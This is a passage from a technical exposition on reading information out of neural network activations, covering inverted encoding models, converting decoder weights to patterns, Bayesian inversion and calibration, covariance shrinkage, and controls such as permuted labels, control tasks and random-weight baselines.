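With several variables, inversion and decoding can differ in more than scale. In the earlier example of two correlated variables, a decoder for z₂ scored up to 0.64 although the layer encoded only z₁. In the joint encoding map, the pattern vector for z₂ is zero, so the inversion has no solution for z₂, or returns almost entirely noise if sampling error makes that vector slightly nonzero. Inverting a joint map is therefore a stricter test than decoding, and much stricter when two patterns are similar.

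Inversion can also use unlabelled data. Replacing S with the total covariance C leaves the weighted solution unchanged, because C differs from S only by variance along the pattern vectors. Estimating C requires activation vectors but no values of the variable, so a researcher with a few thousand labelled sentences can estimate it from millions of unlabelled ones. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, suggest a related use, combining patterns from one dataset with the covariance of another that has the same signals but different noise. The risk is that if the pattern vector is slightly wrong, the formula can suppress part of the real signal along with the interference.

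### From decoder weights to patterns

Since a decoder's weights follow S⁻¹a, they can differ greatly from the pattern vector a. Haufe and colleagues give a more extreme case than the earlier example, with two classes whose averages differ by 3 in the first channel (a measurement, such as one electrode) and not at all in the second. The residual variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The best classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and using both channels instead of the first alone raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

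They also provide a way back from weights to patterns. If v is the list of a decoder's weights, then

pattern = C v / (vᵀC v)

The numerator is the covariance of each unit with the decoder's output, and the denominator is the variance of that output. The formula therefore gives an encoding map fitted to the decoder's output instead of the variable. Haufe and colleagues prove that only this pattern leaves a residual uncorrelated with the output. For a decoder with several outputs, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix.

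In the earlier example, unit 1 carried the number plus the language signal, unit 2 carried only the language signal, and the decoder's weights were (1, −1). The total covariance matrix has rows (50, 49) and (49, 49). Multiplying it by the weights gives (1, 0), and because the output has variance 1, the pattern is also (1, 0). This correctly shows that unit 2 contains no information about the number.

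To test the conversion, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in which the signal of interest made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. They trained three classifiers on each of 100 datasets. The raw weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on the type of regularisation, while the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 or more. All three classifiers had large weights in an area where only the distractor was active. Forcing most weights to zero did not solve this problem, because a sparse set of weights can still correspond to a pattern that covers many channels.

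For an ordinary least-squares decoder, Cv equals a, so the conversion gives the pattern vector divided by the decoding score and adds nothing to a simple encoding map. The conversion is more useful for penalised decoders and classifiers, or when a researcher has the decoder but not the original labels. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) applied it to classifiers of magnetoencephalography signals and kept only the magnitude of each entry, since the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are coded.

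The output of a least-squares decoder explains a share of the activation variance equal to the variable's own share divided by the decoding score, so it can explain far more than the variable does. In the earlier layer, where the variable explains 5% of the variance and the decoding score is 0.09, the decoder's output explains 55%, because most of what the decoder picks up is residual. A share computed from a weak decoder's output is therefore not evidence about the variable.

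Haufe and colleagues warn more generally that a pattern is only as good as the decoder behind it, and that the decoder's accuracy on new data should determine whether to interpret the pattern at all. The conversion also doesn't separate correlated variables, so the pattern for z₂ will still include the effect of z₁. It does give the direction in which activations move as the decoder's output changes, which is why it is also used in experiments that push activations along a direction to see how the network responds.

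### Bayesian inversion and its calibration

Ordinary and weighted inversion return a value for each channel, even when all the channels are functions of a single variable. Six recovered channel values may not correspond to any possible orientation. Bayesian inversion avoids this by going straight to the variable. It assumes that the residual has a normal distribution with covariance S, so that for each candidate value z

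log p(x | z) = −½ (x − W g(z))ᵀS⁻¹(x − W g(z)) + constant

Bayes' rule then multiplies p(x | z) by the prior probability of z and rescales the results to add up to 1. To decode orientation, *TAFKAP* (van Bergen and Jehee, 2021) computes this at 100 equally spaced angles with a flat prior. The mean of the resulting posterior distribution is the decoded value, and the width of the distribution is the uncertainty.

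For a variable that enters the map as a single quantity, the familiar readouts are special cases. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is the weighted inversion and the posterior variance is 1/q. With a normal prior of variance 1, the posterior mean is the decoder's output and the posterior variance is 1/(1 + q). If the variable is a category with equally likely values, choosing the most probable value amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier.

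A posterior is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the errors it actually makes. This depends on S, and a poor estimate can leave the readings unchanged while making the uncertainty badly wrong. Take 100 coordinates, each with weight 1 and residual variance 1, and suppose that every pair of residuals has a correlation of 0.5. If the researcher assumes that the residuals are independent, then q is 100 and the posterior variance is 0.01. The reading is the average of the 100 coordinates, and its true error variance is

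(1 + 99 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.505

The typical error is therefore about seven times larger than stated, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 22% of the time. The correct S gives the same average as the reading but the right variance.

The figure of 0.505 has two parts. Half of each coordinate's residual variance is independent across coordinates, and averaging over 100 coordinates reduces it from 0.5 to 0.005. The other half is common to all the coordinates and moves them along the pattern vector, exactly as a change in the variable would, so averaging does not remove it. A posterior that assumes independence therefore becomes more overconfident as the layer gets wider. With 4,096 such coordinates, its variance is 0.00024, while the true error variance is still 0.5.

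Van Bergen and Jehee (2017), in *Modeling correlated noise is necessary to decode uncertainty*, showed by simulation that decoding suffers most from ignoring noise correlations between voxels with similar orientation preferences. They generated responses from 500 voxels to 1,000 oriented patterns for each of ten simulated observers. The noise included these correlations and equally strong ones unrelated to preference. A decoder that assumed independent noise estimated orientation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 with the true values, but its uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the true uncertainty. Modelling the unrelated correlations made no significant difference. Modelling the correlations between similar voxels raised the rank correlation for uncertainty to about 0.8 and also improved the orientation estimates. The resulting posteriors were almost identical to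 the correct ones, even though the decoder still ignored about half of the shared noise.

Recordings from 18 people confirmed that real noise has this structure. Voxels with similar preferences shared more noise, and modelling this shared noise raised the correlation between presented and decoded orientations from 0.57 to 0.69. The true uncertainty in a brain recording is unknown, so the researchers compared the decoder's uncertainty with how much its estimates varied. Estimates varied more on trials where the decoder was less certain, with a correlation of 0.91, but the decoder that assumed independence showed no such relationship. *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes* (2020) reports that ignoring shared noise also severely harmed Bayesian decoding from retinal cells in dim light.

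Researchers can check the calibration directly in an artificial network because they know the variable's value for every input. On held-out inputs, the squared errors divided by the posterior variances should average about 1, and a 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Passing these checks on one set of texts doesn't guarantee calibration on another, because a change of topic or language can change S.

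The posterior measures how well someone could infer the variable from the activations without knowing the rest of the input, assuming a linear map and a normal residual. It does not measure uncertainty in the network. The residual also may not be normal. In the four-sentence example it was always 7 or −7, which no normal distribution describes well.

### Estimating the residual covariance

Weighted and Bayesian inversion both need S⁻¹. S has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances for 768 units, and about 8.4 million for 4,096 units. With fewer inputs than units, the sample covariance has no inverse. For example, with 500 activation vectors of 768 units, the residuals appear to have zero variance in at least 268 directions, and the formula would give those directions infinite weight.

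Having somewhat more inputs than units isn't enough either. The sample covariance underestimates the variance in some directions by chance, and inverting it gives the most weight to those directions. If there are 1,000 units and 2,000 independent inputs, the residuals are normal and the pattern vector is known exactly, weighted inversion has on average about twice the error variance it would have with the correct S. The error variance calculated from the sample covariance is about half what it would be with the correct S, so the actual error variance is about four times the calculated one.

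Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It mixes the sample covariance Ŝ with a simpler target matrix T:

S_shrunk = (1 − λ) Ŝ + λ T

The target is often a diagonal matrix, which keeps the units' variances and sets the covariances to zero, or a multiple of the identity matrix. A small amount of shrinkage is enough to make the matrix invertible, because it gives every direction some variance. Shrinkage is a compromise between weighted inversion, which the formula gives when λ = 0, and ordinary inversion, which it gives when λ = 1 and the target is the identity. Researchers can choose the λ that makes held-out residuals most probable. Ridge regression does something very similar in a directly fitted decoder by adding a constant to the diagonal of the total covariance matrix.

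The 2017 simulations suggested another approach, which is to model only the correlations that matter. In their original decoder, van Bergen and Jehee assumed that the noise covariance had the form

S = (1 − ρ) diag(τ²) + ρ ττᵀ + σ² WWᵀ

The first term is noise specific to each voxel, with standard deviations τ. The second is noise common to all voxels, and the third is noise shared between voxels with similar preferences. For 500 voxels, this model has 502 parameters, compared with 125,250 for an unrestricted covariance matrix. But if the real noise has a different structure, more data will not correct the error.

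Their 2021 method, TAFKAP, therefore uses shrinkage to estimate the covariance more flexibly. It also accounts for error in the fitted weights. The algorithm draws trials at random with replacement, refits the whole model, and computes a posterior. It repeats this up to 10,000 times and averages the posteriors. If the refitted models give different estimates, the average is wider than any single posterior. Van Bergen and Jehee report that TAFKAP estimated orientation more accurately than support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and in some cases approached the accuracy of the people being scanned, whose own reports were off by about 6 degrees on average. The decoded uncertainty also tracked the precision of the signal better from trial to trial.

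Researchers can often avoid the problem by running more inputs through the network. Estimating the covariance from 262,144 independent activation vectors of 768 units would raise the error variance by only about 0.3%. However, tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller. Shrinkage is still useful when labels are scarce or when the variable has only a few hundred possible inputs.

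### The dispute over what the channels mean

Neuroscientists disagree about how to interpret the recovered channel values. When plotted in order of preferred orientation, the values usually peak around the orientation the person saw. The plot resembles a tuning curve, which shows how strongly a single neuron responds to each orientation, so the width of the peak can look like a measure of how selective the neurons are.

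In 2018, Liu, Cable and Gardner tested this interpretation by varying the contrast of striped patterns. Earlier recordings had shown that contrast changes how strongly a neuron in the visual cortex responds but not the width of its tuning curve. The peaks from the inverted model were still broader at low contrast. In simulations, weakening the neurons' responses without changing their tuning reproduced this broadening almost exactly. Changing the neurons' tuning width could also broaden the peak, so a broader peak could come from either noisier data or less selective neurons.

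Errors in the fitted weights can explain much of this effect, and they matter for networks too. Suppose a researcher estimates the pattern vector of a single variable from n inputs. In a layer with many units, the errors add about tr S/n to its squared length, so ordinary inversion shrinks the readings by a factor of about

|a|² / (|a|² + tr S/n)

For a variable that explains 2% of the variance, tr S is 49 times |a|². The shrinkage factor is 0.95 with 1,000 inputs but only 0.67 with 100. With several overlapping channels, shrinkage is greatest for the differences between neighbouring channels, which the data determine least precisely, so the peak gets broader as well as lower. A researcher who compares two layers this way might conclude that one has a coarser code, when the variable only explains less of that layer's variance.

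Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, accepted that definite conclusions about single neurons cannot be drawn from the width. They argued that the purpose of the method was always to describe the information in a whole population and compare it between conditions. They also criticised fitting a separate encoding map for each contrast, since a difference between the results could then come from the fit, the new data or both. They recommended fitting one map to neutral or balanced data and applying it to every condition.

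This advice removes one source of ambiguity. Inversion is linear, so under a fixed map, a weaker but otherwise identical response would lower the average peak without broadening it. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that the peak might still broaden at low contrast, which they would interpret as a change in the quality of the population's representation.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, replied that the shape of the peak doesn't describe the population either, because it depends on the researcher's choice of channels. Take any invertible matrix P and replace the channels g with new channels Pg. Least squares will now find the weights WP⁻¹, and the predictions stay the same:

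(WP⁻¹)(Pg) = Wg

The two channel sets leave the same residual, explain the same share of variance, and predict the same responses to values outside the training data, so we cannot choose between them by comparing fit. But inverting the second map gives Pĝ instead of ĝ, so the recovered channel values have whatever shape the researcher chose for the channels.

Gardner and Liu simulated neurons that each had a single preferred orientation, but gave the encoding map channels with two peaks about 67 degrees apart. When noise was low, the recovered values also had two peaks. Channels with random shapes fitted just as well and produced random-looking results. Multiplying by P⁻¹ restored the usual single peak in all of these cases.

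The same thing would happen with a network that processes ten possible numbers. A researcher could use ten separate labels as channels, or ten overlapping bumps, each centred on one number. Both sets can describe the same functions of the number. Inversion would return a sharp spike with the labels and a smooth bump with the overlapping bumps, so the shape of the result would not be evidence of whether the layer's code is sharp or smooth.

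Gardner and Liu recommend Bayesian inversion because it gives a distribution over values of the variable, and changing from g to Pg does not affect that distribution. In their simulation, the channels with two peaks gave a posterior with a single peak at the correct orientation. The posterior's width is also interpretable if the estimate of S is good.

Their algebra resolves the question of shape, but part of the reply by Sprague and colleagues still holds. If the recovered values differ between two conditions under one fixed map, they will differ for every equivalent set of channels, since an invertible matrix cannot make different vectors equal. Such a difference is good evidence that the activation patterns differ. A claim that one condition has the narrower or taller peak is weaker, because another choice of P could reverse the order. The argument applies only to models related by an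 invertible matrix. A line and a helix are not related in this way, so a researcher can still compare how much variance each explains.

Scotti, Chen and Golomb (2021) proposed a refined version of the method in *An enhanced inverted encoding model for neural reconstructions*. Yashiro and colleagues used the ordinary formula. Some of their mixed sets contained no patch at the average orientation, so they could ask when the signals came to resemble those for a single orientation equal to the average. The ordinary formula still works well for this question about timing because the answer does not depend on the width of the peak.

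## Ruling out decoding that comes from sample size or network width

A decoder can score well on a variable even if the network didn't learn to represent it. If there are too few inputs, the decoder fits the sample by chance. If the network has enough units, some weighted sum of their activations reproduces the variable even if the network is untrained, because the units compute so many different functions of the input. Testing on new data, the usual check for overfitting, reveals a chance fit. It can't detect decoding that comes from network width, because that decoding also works on new data.

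### What unrelated data would score

Suppose a variable has nothing to do with the activations, and a researcher scores a least-squares fit on the same inputs used to fit it. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves that with p regressors, n inputs and normally distributed noise, the expected R² is

p / (n − 1)

Once the mean is subtracted, n values can vary in n − 1 independent ways, and on average each regressor accounts for one of them.

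A decoder has one regressor per unit, while an encoding map for a single variable has one regressor however many units it predicts. With 4,096 units and 5,000 inputs, the decoder's expected score under the null hypothesis is 4,096/4,999, or 0.82, and the encoding map's expected explained share is 1/4,999, or 0.02%. A companion proof by Soch, *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025), gives the standard deviations, which are 0.008 for the decoder and 0.03% for an encoding map that predicts one unit. The encoding map's standard deviation is usually smaller for a whole layer, because chance errors in different directions partly average out.

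A share of 0.5% would therefore be about 17 standard deviations above chance, while an in-sample decoding score of 0.82 is expected by chance. With 4,097 inputs or fewer, the decoder would fit any variable perfectly.

The difference is obvious on new data. The table compares an unrelated variable with one that the best possible decoder would predict with a score of 0.91, as in the earlier 4,096-dimensional layer. The values are for ordinary least squares, assuming 5,000 independent inputs and normal distributions.

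| Variable | Expected score on the fitted data | Approximate score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the activations | 0.82 | −4.5 |
| Decodable at 0.91 with unlimited data | 0.98 | 0.50 |

With 50,000 inputs, the second variable would score 0.90 on new data. A well-chosen ridge penalty would raise both held-out scores at the smaller sample size.

The small chance level for the explained share depends on the inputs being independent, and tokens from the same document are not. Suppose the 5,000 tokens come from 50 documents of equal length, the variable has one value per document, and differences between documents make up 30% of the activation variance. An unrelated variable would then explain 30%/49, or 0.6%, of the variance on average, about 30 times the figure for independent inputs, so a share of 0.5% would not be evidence that the variable is related to the activations.

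### Held-out documents and permuted labels

The same dependence can spoil a test on held-out data. If some tokens from a document are in the training set and others are in the test set, a decoder can identify the document and output the value it learned for that document. Each document should therefore go entirely into one set or the other.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) shows that the way data is split into training and test sets can change which layers appear to predict best. It re-examined a brain-imaging dataset in which people read short passages, using the layers of the language model GPT2-XL to predict their brain activity. The early and late layers predicted best when sentences were assigned to the two sets at random, but the intermediate layers predicted best when neighbouring sentences were kept together. Layer performance under the two splits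 was strongly negatively correlated, at −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. Under the random split, even features with no linguistic content scored very highly, as long as they changed slowly within a passage and differed between passages.

Researchers also have to choose the units, layer and ridge penalty using only the training set, because choices based on test data can make a decoder look better than it is. For example, if none of 4,096 units is related to the target, about 205 will still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. A decoder refitted to those units will look convincing on the data used to select them.

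Permuting the labels gives a chance level without assuming normality. The researcher shuffles the variable's values among the inputs, repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of penalty, and records the score. After many shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test works equally well for the share of variance explained, and the average share across shuffles estimates how much of the unshuffled share is due to sampling. For a variable with one value per document, the shuffle must move values between documents and give every token in a document the same new value. In the example, shuffling tokens independently would give a chance level of 0.02% instead of the correct 0.6%.

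A restricted shuffle can also rule out a specific alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), decoders predict whether patching in an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a decoder could do well by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors at the same position. It scored the decoders by AUROC, the probability that a decoder ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 decoders reported in the main text beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position alone can't explain.

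Some shuffled controls cannot show whether a decoder overfits a wide layer. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trained its control to predict shuffled targets from the true physical state, and used the resulting error as the 100% mark for all models. Because that control never receives any activations, it mainly measures how well an uninformed guess does. The study protects against overfitting by keeping whole episodes out of training.

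### Control tasks

A decoder can memorise facts that remain useful on held-out text. For example, the word "the" occurs in nearly every document, so a decoder that has learned which activations go with "the" can label it correctly in new sentences even if the activations contain no general code for grammar.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a decoder to predict it. The label is the same wherever the word appears, so the decoder can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their labels. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

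When decoding 45 parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a multilayer perceptron (a small nonlinear network) was hardly more accurate than a linear decoder but memorised far more.

| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same perceptron with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

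The linear decoder's 71.2% is still well above chance, so linearity does not prevent memorisation. The comparison also affected the ranking of layers, because a linear decoder was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which may explain the higher accuracy there.

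Low selectivity can have more than one cause. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a pretrained model prompted to do the task reached 74.5% accuracy on the random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Prompting was therefore the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that accuracy on random labels does not necessarily come from the decoder alone. If the activations identify the word, they already contain the information the control task requires.

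In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to favouring selective decoders. If the goal is to estimate how much information about a property the activations contain, the best decoder gives the closest estimate, and extracting the information is no different from learning the task. But under mild assumptions, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence did, so measuring the amount reveals nothing about the network. This is the reason already given for keeping decoders simple.

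Their alternative to random labels is more useful here. They compare a decoder fitted to the full activations with one fitted to a version that keeps only the identity of the word. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher with BERT's activations than with word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. A researcher can make the same comparison with linear decoders and R². A researcher can also put different words in the training and test sets. Memorised labels then don't help, so a decoder that still succeeds must have found something that generalises across words.

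### Why wide random networks are easy to decode

A variable that is decodable from an untrained network can pass all of these checks. Its decoder generalises to new documents, outperforms one trained on shuffled labels and may even work for new words. Alain and Bengio noticed the basic effect in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where the randomly initialised layers of a digit-recognition network already provided useful features.

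Width explains much of it. Let ψ(x, ω) be the output of a unit with random weights ω for the input x. Suppose the variable can be written as a weighted average over all the units that could be drawn:

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x, ω)

A layer of d random units contains d draws of ω. If the decoder gives each unit the weight β(ω)/d, its output is a sample average of the same quantity. Sample averages become more accurate as the sample grows, and Kutluozen and colleagues, building on work by Rahimi and Recht from 2007, show that the expected squared error is at most

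K²R² / d

K limits the size of a unit's output, and R² is the mean square of β. R² is small for a variable that varies smoothly with the input in the way these units do. If K is 1, R² is 10 and the variable has variance 1, then 1,000 random units are enough for an expected error of at most 0.01, or a decoding score of about 0.99. The argument does not involve training. The decoder uses only a few of the many functions the units compute, so the variable can account for a very small share of the activation variance.

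The bound guarantees that good weights exist, but a given sample may be too small to find them. The bound is also weak for variables that change abruptly as the input changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* describes a small transformer trained on division with remainders modulo 97, where changing a number by 1 can change the answer completely. A nonlinear output stage got about 95% of the answers right, but a linear decoder fitted to the same activations got only about 20%. Linear decoding can therefore fail even in a trained network that does the task well.

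### Random-weight baselines

The direct check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. The results of this check vary widely between fields.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) decoded chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from a network trained to build promising drug molecules, and found that training barely changed the decoding scores. The decoding score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with trained weights and 0.581 with random ones, and no property differed by more than 0.036. Yet only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules. The paper concludes that its decoders were insensitive to what training had achieved, and does not treat their success as evidence of learned chemistry. This is the right reading, since a trained network could still rely on a property that was decodable before training.

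Language models usually show a larger gap between trained and random weights. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that random weights did significantly worse than trained ones on average across 247 grammatical tasks. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features scored 0.80 in the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 in a random copy, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copy's above-chance score to similarities between the input vectors for different tokens, which persist through the random layers.

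One random network isn't always a sufficient baseline. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) decoded the sentiment of sentences from untrained models with an average accuracy of 57.8% and a maximum of 76%. It also cites a 2017 result in which random weights reached 80.7% on a standard sentiment dataset. A trained model that scores 75% could therefore look much better than an untrained one or no better, depending on the random initialisation used for comparison.

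*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) compared ELMo with a baseline that kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers learned. It also replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the activations, including the bits needed for the decoder. Description length is greater when the decoder needs many examples or large, finely tuned weights. The trained and random models differed greatly in description length, even where the random models had surprisingly good accuracy.

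The number of units a decoder needs can provide a similar clue. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) used image models to predict the responses of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A random model came close to a trained one only when the fit could combine hundreds of units for each neuron, as expected from the random-feature argument.

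### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues ask for more than a good decoding score before calling a network a "linear world model" of a set of variables. Let z̃ be the variables, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The activations must have the form

x = W z̃ + μ + e, with E|e|² ≤ σ² |W|²

where μ is the mean, the columns of W are the pattern vectors and e is the residual. The number σ² limits the residual variance relative to |W|², the variance that the variables account for. The explained share is therefore at least 1/(1 + σ²), and at σ² = 0 the activations are nothing but a linear image of the variables. Since almost any network meets the definition for a large enough σ², the label is a matter of degree. A network with a share of 0.18 has 4.6 times as much residual variance as explained variance.

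At the opposite end is what they call a kernel machine, a network that computes a rich set of functions from which the variables happen to be linearly readable. They propose three diagnostics to locate a network between these extremes:

- **Reverse predictivity** is the explained share, which they also divide by the spectral ceiling.
- **Spectral concentration** uses only the top r principal components, where r is the number of independent variables. It is the average fraction of each component's variance that the variables explain linearly, so it measures whether they occupy the leading directions.
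- **Out-of-distribution generalisation** is the accuracy of a decoder fitted under one condition and tested under another.

Low scores count against a linear world model, but high scores do not establish one.

### The simulation

To check the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed cosine functions with random frequencies. The resulting 256 numbers were the input to a two-layer network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others learned to report the two variables through a linear output. Half of the trained set-ups used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the third diagnostic, the researchers fitted decoders to the inner part of the square and tested them on the outer part. These are the results for networks with 1,024 units:

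| Network | Decoding score | Explained share | Spectral concentration | Score on the outer part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The random networks already had a decoding score of nearly 1 at about 100 units. At 1,024 units, the explained share differed most clearly between the random and trained networks. As the random networks grew, their explained share levelled off at about 0.2, rather than falling towards zero as it would if all the added variance were unrelated to the variables. The fixed cosine functions probably contribute to this, since the two variables already explain 25% of the variance in the network's input.

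Weight decay raises the share because reading from a low-variance direction takes large weights, and penalising those weights moves the variables into directions with more variance. The two trained networks perform the same task equally well, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.99 does not come from how accurately they encode the variables.

### Vision transformers

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and drew each scene in an underwater style and a Western style. They then decoded the figures' positions, given by twelve coordinates, from the activations of DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The activation vectors had 768 dimensions and came from the token that summarises the whole image.

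| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding score, fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Decoding score, cross-validated penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Explained share | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Fraction of spectral ceiling, underwater style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The first two rows show that using the same penalty for both networks can understate a random-weight baseline's score. The random network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained network's, so its decoder needed larger weights, and the same penalty shrank them more. Choosing the penalty separately for each network doubled the random network's score. This choice hardly affected the explained share, which training raised about ninefold.

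Decoders also transferred partly between the visual styles. With activations averaged over image patches, the correlation between decoded and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. With random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues regard transfer as their strongest evidence that pretraining aligns activations with the variables. But correlation ignores errors of scale, which were very large. With the summary token, the uncorrected R² across styles was −58.8. After they rescaled the outputs using half of the new style's data, R² was 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other way, compared with at most 0.02 for random weights. The styles partly share the directions in activation space that encode the variables, but a decoder trained on one style would be of little use on the other.

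All six pretrained transformers had an explained share 0.15 to 0.24 higher than their random versions. But within the DINOv3 family, the largest model decoded better than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) despite having a lower explained share (0.17 against 0.26). Dividing by the spectral ceiling does not remove this decline. A larger model may represent more information besides the positions, which would lower the positions' share without making them harder to decode.

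On photographs of faces, the pretrained models reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, and those with random weights reached 7 to 11%. This pattern did not hold on three standard sets of simple images, each showing one object against a plain background. The table gives the results for DINOv3, with the pretrained network first and random weights second.

| Image set | Decoding score | Explained share | Fraction of ceiling |
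|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, the random network had the higher share although its decoding was much worse. Simple properties such as position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels in such images, and this carries over to a random network that stays close to its input. In the raw pixels of 3D Shapes, the variables explain 84% of the variance. On MPI3D, the order reverses after dividing by the ceiling, because nearly all of the random network's variance lies in a few directions. Another model, CLIP, had a higher share than its random version on both dSprites and MPI3D, so random networks do not always have the higher share on these images.

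The comparison also depends on how the variables are coded in the map. On 3D Shapes, pretrained DINOv3 was 0.56 below its random version when the angle was coded as a sine and cosine, but 0.08 above it when every variable was coded as a single ordered quantity. The difference between the pretrained and random versions kept the same sign under all three codings tested in only four of the six pairings of transformer and image set.

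For the cartoon scenes, a linear decoder recovered the positions from the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32 with a score of 0.995, better than from any of the transformers. The positions explained 17% of the pixel variance, which is 42% of the ceiling, compared with 26 to 38% of the ceiling for the six transformers' summary vectors. Training therefore moved DINOv3 far from its random initialisation, but no closer to a linear world model than the raw pixels are. A comparison with the raw input is therefore useful alongside the random-weight baseline.

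### Is dominance of variance a fair standard?

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures underrate several kinds of code. A variable may lie in a low-variance direction, follow a curve or be active on only a few inputs. In superposition, a network packs more variables into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the variables share directions. They suggest transfer tests or sparse autoencoders for sparse, low-variance and superposed codes, and nonlinear methods for curved ones. A low share of explained variance rules out only a linear world model of the chosen variables, and Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect general-purpose networks to be linear world models.

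Requiring variables to explain a large share of the variance is a fair standard for one claim, that a network organises its inputs mainly around those variables. Some descriptions of "world models" inside networks imply this claim, and a good decoding score gives little support for it. The share of variance explained tests it directly, because a network could not be organised mainly around variables that account for 2% of the variance in its activations.

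This standard is too strict for the ordinary claim that a network represents a variable. Dividing by the spectral ceiling helps when a layer encodes many variables equally strongly, but not when it encodes a few much more strongly than the rest, as with the easy and hard properties in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. The standard is also too lenient, since on 3D Shapes a random network passes it more easily than a trained one.

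The share might still deserve special weight if it predicted how a representation behaves in new situations, but Kutluozen and colleagues have found little evidence of this so far. They expect directions from networks with low diagnostic scores to work on familiar inputs but degrade on new combinations or under changed conditions. When they held out half of the combinations of two variables, however, performance followed the decoding score, not the share. On dSprites, pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.42 on the new combinations and the random version 0.17, even though the random version had almost seven times the share. The smallest and largest DINOv3 models also transferred between visual styles about equally well, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.48, even though their shares differed.

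## Testing whether the network uses the decoded part

A network may not use a variable even if the variable passes every control for spurious decoding. The decoding score and the explained share depend only on the variable and one layer's activations, not on what the network later computes from them. In the four-sentence example, unit 1 copies the number and unit 2 depends on the language. One network could compute its output from unit 1 alone, and another from unit 2 alone. Both measures would be the same in the two networks, but only the first would use the number.

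### Small variance, large influence

The influence of a direction depends on how much the activations vary along it and on how strongly later layers respond to it. Let u₁ and u₂ be uncorrelated activations along two directions, and let the output be

y = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂

If uᵢ has standard deviation σᵢ, it contributes σᵢ² to the activation variance and bᵢ²σᵢ² to the output variance.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Downstream weight | Share of activation variance | Share of output variance |
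|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 5 | 0.04% | 99% |
| u₂ | 50 | 0.01 | 99.96% | 1% |

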